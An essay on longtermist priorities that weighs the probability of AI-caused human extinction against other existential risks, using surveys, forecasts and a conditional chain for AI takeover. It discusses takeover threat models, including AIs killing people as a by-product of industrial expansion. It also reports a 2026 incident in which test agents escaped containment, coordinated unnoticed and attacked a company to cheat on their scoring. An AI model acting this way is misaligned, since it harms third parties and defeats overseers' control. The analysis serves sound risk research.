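# Is near-term extinction risk from AI small compared with other existential risks, and where should longtermists focus?

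## What do extinction, existential catastrophe and trajectory change mean?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in decisions people make today. Longtermists argue that if humanity or its descendants last for millions of years, and perhaps settle other star systems, then nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so a small but lasting effect on their lives could outweigh a large effect on people alive now. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, defines strong longtermism as the view that the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of today's most important decisions.

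Longtermists have to work out which present actions have lasting effects. Many have answered that they should work to prevent human extinction. Some now argue that extinction from AI is unlikely compared with other ways the long-run future could go badly, and that effort should shift toward preventing those. But people in this debate use "extinction" to mean quite different events, and the argument changes depending on which one they mean.

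### Astronomical waste and Maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. If computers can't support human minds, but ten billion biological humans could live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

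Bostrom concluded from these figures that, for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of faster technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hasten or delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. In a simplified case where a settled future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable each year, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. One extra percentage point of risk that it never happens would lose a hundredth of its expected value, as much as ten million years of delay.

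He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so the category was wider than extinction from the start.

The argument assumes that value adds up across people, at least in large part, and that later lives don't count for much less because they come later. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which obligations are owed mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and the non-existence of possible future people is no loss. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of those alive at the time, by about 40 years each on his figures. He thought this made existential risk very important but did not make it completely outweigh other concerns, unless people now alive have some real chance of living to enjoy a colonized universe. In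 that case they would have to weigh safety against speed, since many would die of old age while waiting.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom condensed the conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He suggested it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral aims. The rule sorts futures into only two classes, so turning an acceptable future into a better one counts for nothing.

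### Beckstead's reply

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Nick Beckstead accepted that what matters most about our actions is how they affect humanity's long-term potential. But he did not think it followed that reducing existential risk is the best way to protect or increase that potential.

Beckstead's alternative used the idea of a development trajectory, a rough summary of how the world unfolds over time: how rich and happy people are, what technologies they have, and how well things are going overall. Doing good can bring immediate benefits, such as curing a child's blindness. It can also speed up development, so that things that would have happened anyway happen sooner. Or it can change the trajectory itself. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, he wrote, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly accelerated history. By contrast,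 another group of men could easily have written a different US Constitution, and once it existed it became hard to change.

Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of a trajectory change. There could be many smaller ones, in values, social norms or political systems, and the astronomical numbers apply to these too. In a later restatement, Beckstead added that astronomical waste may lie in the quality of future lives as well as in the size of the population. Making an enormous future one millionth better would be worth an enormous amount. Preventing extinction would be worth even more, but where an extra year of work would achieve more also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

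A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the comparison exact. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K the expected value of the future if none does. Write b for the baseline, in which one wastes one's time or money, and x for the action under consideration. The gain from acting is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The left-hand term is the action's existential impact, and the right-hand term is its trajectory impact. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 80% and K is 50 units. Raising P to 81% gains half a unit, and so does raising K by 1.25%, to 50.625, while P stays the same. A longtermist should then be indifferent between a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 1.25% improvement in the futures where no catastrophe happens, although under maxipok only the first counts.

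After reading Beckstead's post in advance, Bostrom replied by email that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state. He thought the concept of existential catastrophe was most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they are spread evenly across the range. He also mentioned the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, in which case small early differences would matter little.

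Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He argued that without high confidence that civilisations converge in this way, the astronomical waste argument alone cannot justify prioritising existential risk reduction over other trajectory changes. The 2026 critique of Maxipok continues this dispute.

But many trajectory changes have effects that nobody can foresee, which was a problem for his own position. He therefore leaned towards broad measures, such as better education and better political systems, over trying to cause particular changes in the distant future. Anyone who argues for moving effort towards trajectory changes has to say how predictable the effects of those changes are.

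### The terms, and four cases

In March 2025, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and Forethought, distinguished human extinction from total extinction. Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, including any descendant species, posthumans and uploaded minds. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. Human extinction doesn't entail total extinction, because an AI civilisation might survive, or another species might evolve high intelligence and build its own civilisation.

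An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value. This matches Bostrom's definition only if "extinction" means the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life.

"Trajectory change" has a broad and a narrow sense. The EA Forum wiki entry *Trajectory change* defines it broadly, as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future. A post on the same site, *past and future trajectory changes*, restricts the term to improvements made by means other than preventing existential catastrophe. Comparing trajectory change with preventing catastrophe requires the narrow sense, which is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

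Here is how four cases come out.

| Case | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes, unless AI survives or another technological species evolves | Yes, unless such a successor recovers most of the value |
| Misaligned AI kills everyone and spreads through space | Yes | No, if AI counts as intelligent life | Yes, unless the AI civilisation is itself very valuable |
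| Misaligned AI takes control and keeps some humans alive | No | No | Yes, if most potential value is gone |
| A permanent human dictatorship | No | No | Yes, if most potential value is gone; otherwise a harmful trajectory change |

(Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.)

An engineered pandemic that killed all humans would probably leave much of the rest of life on Earth unharmed, so a new technological species might evolve in time. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thought this very unlikely, because cumulative technological culture like ours does not seem to be something that evolution produces repeatedly. If he is right, a pandemic that kills all humans before AI can sustain itself is close to total extinction, and may even be the main route to it.

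How an AI takeover is classified depends on what the AI does afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe without human extinction.

The dictatorship is the hardest to classify. A cruel or stagnant regime that never ends would destroy most of what the future could have held, while a mild one might destroy a tenth of it, and the definition's threshold lies somewhere in between. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that the notion is not completely clear, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time. For example, a regime might look certain to last forever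 and then collapse by luck after 500 years. Its founding would count as an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects at the time, but not if judged by the outcome.

### Do AI successors count as survivors?

MacAskill drew his distinction during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, Toby Tremlett (2025) asked users to vote on whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures where "we" survive. A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. A world under an immortal dictator would also fall on the "value of the future" side.

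MacAskill pointed out that an AI that takes over the world will normally still exist afterwards, so a takeover is not total extinction even if it kills everyone. By this reasoning, most work on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) improves the futures in which "we" survive and does little to prevent extinction. Someone could therefore vote for better futures because they think the most important task in the world is to stop a superintelligence from killing all humans, but he suspected that few voters would understand the question that way.

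He suggested replacing the two options with four: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Alignment work belongs mostly to the last. The list also shows a gap in the formula above, which sets the value of every catastrophe at zero. If an AI takeover counts as a catastrophe, work to make AI-controlled futures less bad has no value under the formula, however much good it does.

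Others in the same discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), were less willing to count AI systems as survivors. Tremlett himself said he had meant "extinction" to include a world with non-conscious machines and no humans. David Manheim called such a world the most likely default, arguing that people have little control over AI systems and that nobody knows how to create sentience. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that AI successors would be alive or matter morally, and compared them to viruses.

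Much of this depends on whether the AIs would be conscious. MacAskill put the chance of there being many conscious AIs after a takeover at 80% or more. Manheim found this surprising, since non-conscious systems might be simpler to build and just as useful. Colbourn was doubtful because AI shares no biology or evolutionary history with us. Fin Moorhouse answered with the octopus, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates was a very simple worm. If octopuses are conscious, then either consciousness arose more than once or a worm with a basic nervous system already had it, in which case it would seem easy to reproduce. This answers the point about ancestry reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to the point about biology, since octopuses and humans both have neurons.

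Even conscious AI successors might suffer, or use a galaxy's resources for something worthless. How much value the AI's future holds therefore matters more to a longtermist than whether it counts as "survival", which is a poor guide to that value.

The choice of definition can change the estimates a lot. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, largely because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. MacAskill guessed a 1% to 5% chance of passing a point of no return this century, after which technological intelligence never evolves again and all life eventually dies out. Colbourn, who discounts AI successors, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without a moratorium. These are quick comments on a forum, and definitions explain only part of the gap, because Colbourn also expects misaligned AI to wipe out the biosphere by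 default.

### The argument for a shift

The case for moving effort away from extinction also depends on the definition. If AI successors count as survivors, it is easy to show that AI poses little extinction risk, but acting on that conclusion would change much less than it seems, because most alignment work already counts as "better futures" work. If extinction means human extinction, showing that the risk is low requires evidence about what a misaligned AI would do to people, and acting on the conclusion could divert effort from work meant to keep them alive.

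With "extinction" open to either reading, the argument runs:

1. The probability that AI causes extinction in the near term, between now and 2100, is small compared with other existential risks.
2. Other bad outcomes, including permanent losses of value in futures where humanity survives, carry more expected loss than near-term extinction from AI.
3. People today can influence those outcomes predictably, in ways that last, and with at least as much effect per unit of extra effort as they would have by preventing extinction.
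4. Therefore longtermists should shift effort from preventing extinction to improving the futures in which humanity survives.

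## How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the near term?

The first premise of that argument depends on the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Most of the figures people quote also include permanent disempowerment, and several have no deadline. In the best-known exercise to estimate the risk of extinction alone, in 2022, the median probability by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting.

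### Surveys and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June through October 2022. Its announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes two groups of participants, experts in fields that bear on existential risk and "superforecasters" who had predicted events accurately over short periods. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median expert put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

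Individual answers on AI were much further apart than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work through their differences. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

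The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts are about catastrophe rather than extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to cause a disaster by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Without either condition, the median was 5%, according to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Extinction that took five years or less would count as such a disaster, so the same experts should give it a probability lower than 5%. A slow extinction, over many decades, might never meet the definition.

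AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a much larger population. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or journals how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats both figures and the question's wording. The question has no deadline, so someone who expects disaster in 2300 could still give a high probability.

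AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. This time the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median had doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, which Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, took as a sign that the field can't agree on anything.

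AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people to take its survey, and about 10% responded. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The sample also leaves out many people who work on the most advanced systems, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Those researchers might be more or less worried than the people who responded.

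Leaders in AI safety and existential risk give higher numbers. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not mention AI, though most respondents probably had it in mind. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Critics pointed out that people who attend such a meeting usually already think the risk is high.

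In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, published a set of estimates that separates the outcomes other surveys combine. He gave:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years

These categories overlap. Of the 20 points for mass death, 11 come from takeovers, so Christiano thought most people would survive in about half of takeover scenarios. The other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars. Takeovers and mass deaths from other causes total 31%, which leaves 15 points for futures that go permanently wrong without either. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, so he gave no number for extinction alone. He also warned that his percentages had only half a significant figure, since he might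 say 33% one day and 66% another.

| Who, and when | Horizon | Extinction alone | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.38% | No figure |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | By 2100 | 3% | No figure |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), 2023 | None | No figure | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), December 2024 | None | No figure | 10% |
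| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | By 2100 | No figure | 25%, from any cause |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Ten years after powerful AI | No figure (20% that most people die) | 46%, for any irreversibly damaged future |
| Greg Colbourn, 2025 | None stated | About 90% without a moratorium | No figure |

The figures in the survey rows are medians. No row has figures in both columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the wider risk is extinction.

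### When the wide number passes for the narrow one

Writers often quote figures from the right-hand column as if they were estimates of extinction alone. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported that experts gave an average estimate of 5% for AI causing human extinction, but this was the median answer to the AI Impacts question, which also covers disempowerment. The Institute itself wrote in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, and linked to a news story about his "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability of disaster. Amodei had given 25% as the chance that things go very badly, which covers much more than extinction.

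Headlines also present non-numerical statements about loss of control as extinction warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Most people count loss of control as an existential catastrophe, but in Christiano's 2023 estimates, most humans survived in half of such cases.

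News coverage can also change a forecast's time horizon. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortened this to "this decade", which would leave little more than three years.

Correcting these mistakes lowers the estimate of extinction but doesn't make the future look safer, because the probability moves to outcomes in which people survive without control over what happens next. Advocates of a shift want longtermists to take these outcomes, among others, more seriously.

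### Building the probability step by step

A chain of conditional probabilities shows where people disagree. For AI to cause extinction by way of a takeover, four things have to happen. Someone builds AI powerful enough to take over, it is misaligned, it succeeds in taking control, and humanity then dies out. People might also use AI to kill everyone without any AI taking over, which needs a separate term:

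P(extinction by 2100) = P(A) × P(M given A) × P(T given A and M) × P(E given T) + P(H)

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Term | What has to happen | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Powerful AI exists by 2080 | 80% | 80% |
| M | Some of it is misaligned and would take control if it could | 40% | 32% |
| T | It succeeds | 40% | 12.8% |
| E | Humanity dies out by 2100 as a result | 25% | 3.2% |
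| H | People use AI to kill everyone, with no AI takeover | 0.3% | Added at the end |

The total is 3.5%. This is close to the AI experts' median in the tournament, though people could reach the same total with quite different inputs.

For the first term, the AI Impacts researchers' median date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042 in December 2024, as Portfolio reports. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2098. The two milestones sound almost the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that researchers' opinions on timing are not very stable. An 80% chance by 2080 lies between the two answers.

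No survey measures the next two terms, M and T, well. Christiano's 22% estimate for a takeover corresponds to the product of the first three terms, and is higher than the 12.8% here. His estimate allows for efforts to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% with realistic efforts and about 50% with none, so much of the disagreement over M and T is about how well developers and governments will respond.

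The fourth term, E, matters most for distinguishing extinction from disempowerment. The 25% follows a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but his guess covers the 300 years after a takeover, so a figure for 2100 should be somewhat lower. E depends on whether a misaligned AI would have any reason to spare people, and informed people disagree about that. Changing E leaves the probability of a takeover at 12.8%, but the total would fall to 0.9% if E were 5% and rise to 9.9% if E were 75%.

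The value of H could also be too low, since AI could give many more people the means of mass killing. Christiano gave a 9% chance of most humans dying without a takeover, thirty times the 0.3% in the table, and said that he had implicitly treated mass death of this kind as nearly the same thing as extinction. If H were 9%, human use of AI would account for most of the extinction risk. But few people want everyone dead, and an attacker would have to reach people who live in isolation or take shelter. The superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and they thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

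Small disagreements about the probability of each step grow when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the first four steps a 25% chance gets 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. Someone who gives each step about 42% gets the AI experts' 3%. Reaching Colbourn's 90% through a takeover requires an average of 97.4% across the four steps.

Chains like this can produce estimates that are too low. Each value has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people tend to forget when they estimate the steps separately. For example, if an AI was misaligned enough to seize control from humanity, that is evidence about how it will treat humanity afterwards. T also has to cover every attempt by every sufficiently capable system over several decades, and only one attempt has to succeed.

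### Why the risk might be very low

Killing every human is hard. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes how Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for ways that AI could do it. They studied nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

Nuclear war seems unlikely to cause human extinction even if an AI set off every warhead, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave some 800,000 alive, enough to rebuild a population, so an AI would need several pathogens or a way to hunt down the survivors. Heating the climate is perhaps the surest method. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable, although producing them in secret would be difficult.

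The RAND researchers could not rule out extinction in the last two cases. But they thought an AI would have to aim for it, gain control of physical systems, get people to help or keep them from noticing, and then keep itself running without human workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related, more formal argument that civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct, and that a process that wrecks global institutions would need another mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

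This is good evidence against extinction as an accident, or as a quick side effect of some other disaster. It also supports a low value for H, since human attackers would face the same difficulties. It is much weaker evidence about E. An AI that had already taken control of the world would have the physical systems that RAND thought would be very hard to obtain, as well as unlimited time and nobody able to stop it. The remaining obstacle would be the lack of a motive, but an AI could kill everyone without wanting to if it used up the land and energy people need to live.

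In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes, or sets of similar past events, for the arrival of superhuman AI and calculated how often extinction followed in each. His estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how one combines the classes. His average estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control were much higher, at 16% to 26%.

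The estimated chance that AI causes extinction depends heavily on the reference class. Grouping AI with asteroids, supernovae and other proposed causes of extinction gives a chance of at most 0.056%. The estimate is much higher if AI is compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species, because up to 67% of large animal species in some places died out soon after humans arrived.

No past invention has caused human extinction, but such a short record doesn't prove the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical starting point, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. Under this prior, after n dangerous inventions without an extinction, the next one has a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) chance of causing extinction. That chance is 4.5% after ten such inventions and 0.5% after a hundred, so the estimate depends on how many inventions someone counts as dangerous. The clean record is also less reassuring than it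 looks, because nobody would be alive to record an invention that had killed everyone.

Freitas-Groff offered these figures as starting points for further argument. They make an estimate of one in a million hard to defend, but they also give little support to an estimate above 50% unless one relies almost entirely on what humans have done to other species.

The superforecasters' 0.38% is the best-known low estimate. They had shown they could predict events a few months or years ahead, which gives them an advantage over most people who offer opinions on this subject. But nobody has a record of predicting unprecedented events over eighty years, and the superforecasters' shorter-range record on AI is poor. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had given a median chance of 2.3% that this would happen by 2025,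 and the experts had given 8.6%.

Forecasters have kept revising in the same direction since then. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on the Institute's panel expected AI to affect society more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their date for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

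The panel's conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how much this should raise an estimate of extinction risk. An expert who became certain that AI progress would be rapid would raise their forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. Underestimating AI progress could explain part of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the higher estimates, but even a fivefold increase would leave the superforecasters below 2%. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about misalignment, takeover and what happens to people afterwards.

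### Why it might be very high

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that human extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods. They argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. They also argue that developers train neural networks without writing in their goals directly, and can't read those goals from the result. According to the summary of the book in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, developers also can't expect the goals they trained for to last once a system can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no human interference, and that a superintelligence would win any resulting conflict with humans.

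They put M, T and E all close to 100%, given A. Their case is most persuasive for M, because developers lack a reliable way to check what goals a large network has. But they also need several further claims. One is that an AI's goals will miss human interests so completely that it gives people nothing, even when keeping them alive would use very little of its resources. Another is that humans will get no useful warning, or will waste it. If weaker systems visibly misbehave first, developers have a chance to learn from them or to stop.

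Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that corrections made to a weak system may fail once it is much stronger, and that the first failure at that level would leave no chance to try again. This is a serious objection to relying on trial and error, but it supports a high probability of takeover better than it supports near-certainty. The objection depends on how suddenly capabilities grow and how developers behave under pressure, and nobody can predict either with 95% confidence.

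Colbourn's 90% is also conditional on there being no moratorium. If he thought a moratorium had a 50% chance and would remove the risk while it lasted, his unconditional estimate would be 45%. His supporters could object to the calculation that requires 97.4% at every step, arguing that all the steps are likely together because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. That is a fair point about M and T, but E still depends on what goals a misaligned AI would have, and not knowing how to align it doesn't settle that.

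Several people who have worked inside the leading companies give estimates between the forecasters' and Colbourn's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without specifying a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

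These people know the technology well, and many have an interest in downplaying the danger. But journalists and campaigners choose whom to quote. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation concerned about AI risk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were over-represented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also interviewed by Palisade, put the risk at 10% or more.

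*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such numbers, low and high, because no validated model or method produces them. The criticism is largely right, and asking more forecasters won't solve the problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, the same as the researchers' latest answer, but he warned that the models were probably repeating published polls. Probability estimates are still useful for finding disagreements and checking whether someone's priorities fit their beliefs. People who divide their money or careers between causes have to act on some view of these risks, even if they never write it down.

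Given the evidence, a few percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, although the chance could be several times lower or higher. A 3.5% chance, for example, is about 1 in 29. The evidence does not support treating the risk as negligible.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as SMARTmania reports, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to a Bloomberg analysis carried in Greek by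 Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the breach while it was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The incident is direct evidence about both M and T. The agents pursued a goal their developers had not intended and attacked a real company to achieve it, which makes M look more likely than it did when misalignment was mostly a theoretical worry. They also escaped containment and coordinated in large numbers without anyone at OpenAI noticing in time, which bears on T. Anyone whose estimate was low because they believed developers would keep such systems isolated, or would spot trouble at once, should raise it.

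But breaking into one company falls far short of taking control of the world against organised resistance, and the agents were looking for information about a test. Their behaviour doesn't show what a system with far greater power would do to people, so the incident is almost no evidence about E. It can't be used to estimate a rate for M or T either, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble, and because developers had assigned these agents hacking tasks.

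Public failures also change how people act. By mid-September, Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed. In their written answers, members of the Institute's panel disagreed about whether such early warnings would lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If they do, the incidents of 2026 could be evidence that the danger was greater than many forecasters thought, and could also have helped to reduce it.

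## If misaligned AI took control, would people die out?

No AI takeover has ever happened, so any estimate of E, the chance of extinction given a takeover, depends on arguments about what the AI would want and what it would give up by sparing people. MacAskill thinks the human species would probably survive, while Yudkowsky and Soares put E close to 100%.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The 25% used for E in the earlier example comes from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). It is Ryan Greenblatt's guess for the 300 years after misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. He expected about half of the people alive at the time to die, but described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His broad definition of death includes an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent, but not "uploading" a person (copying their mind into a computer) if they would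 be content with that on reflection.

Killing large numbers of people might help an AI take control or keep it, and failed attempts could also kill many. Greenblatt thought the struggle for control could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would be more dangerous in this respect, because they would find it harder to win without killing.

Once in control, the AIs would probably expand their industry very fast. They might boil the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Unless they had a reason to keep people alive, everyone would die as a by-product.

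An AI might also actively want people dead or altered. Humans feature so heavily in its training that it could end up with strange goals about them. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of existing humans.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
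|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Struggle for control | No figure (25% of people die on average) | 5%, if expansion doesn't |
| Deliberate killing | 8% | 4% |

The right-hand column adds up to 24%, close to his overall figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

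Greenblatt later became a little less hopeful. In a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimated about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. He added that much depended on what counts as extinction.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt's figures for industrial expansion depend on his view that the AIs would give up very little by keeping people alive. The AIs could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then carry on. He thought this would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay, but he put the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use. Even leaving the Earth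 habitable would probably mean giving up less than a billionth.

MacAskill made a similar argument in May 2026, in the discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). He estimated that all of present-day civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the resources in the solar system alone, and thought the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. A very weak motive would therefore be enough for an AI to keep people alive. Some AIs might care about people a little, keep promises they had made to win human allies, or want to study humans for science.

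Misaligned AIs might also spare people as part of a trade, which Greenblatt thought slightly more important than kindness. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for having kept humans alive. A more speculative version is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each can work out how the other would reason. Christiano gave an example in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). A civilisation that had kept control of its AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so kindness would be a precaution that took few resources.

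Greenblatt put the chance of at least a small motive to protect people, from whatever source, at 85%. He gave a small motive a 20% chance of failing, which leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that people would be protected. He then raised this to about 75%, because some AIs might have a much stronger motive and others might not want to expand quickly. The remaining 25% is the figure for industrial expansion in the table.

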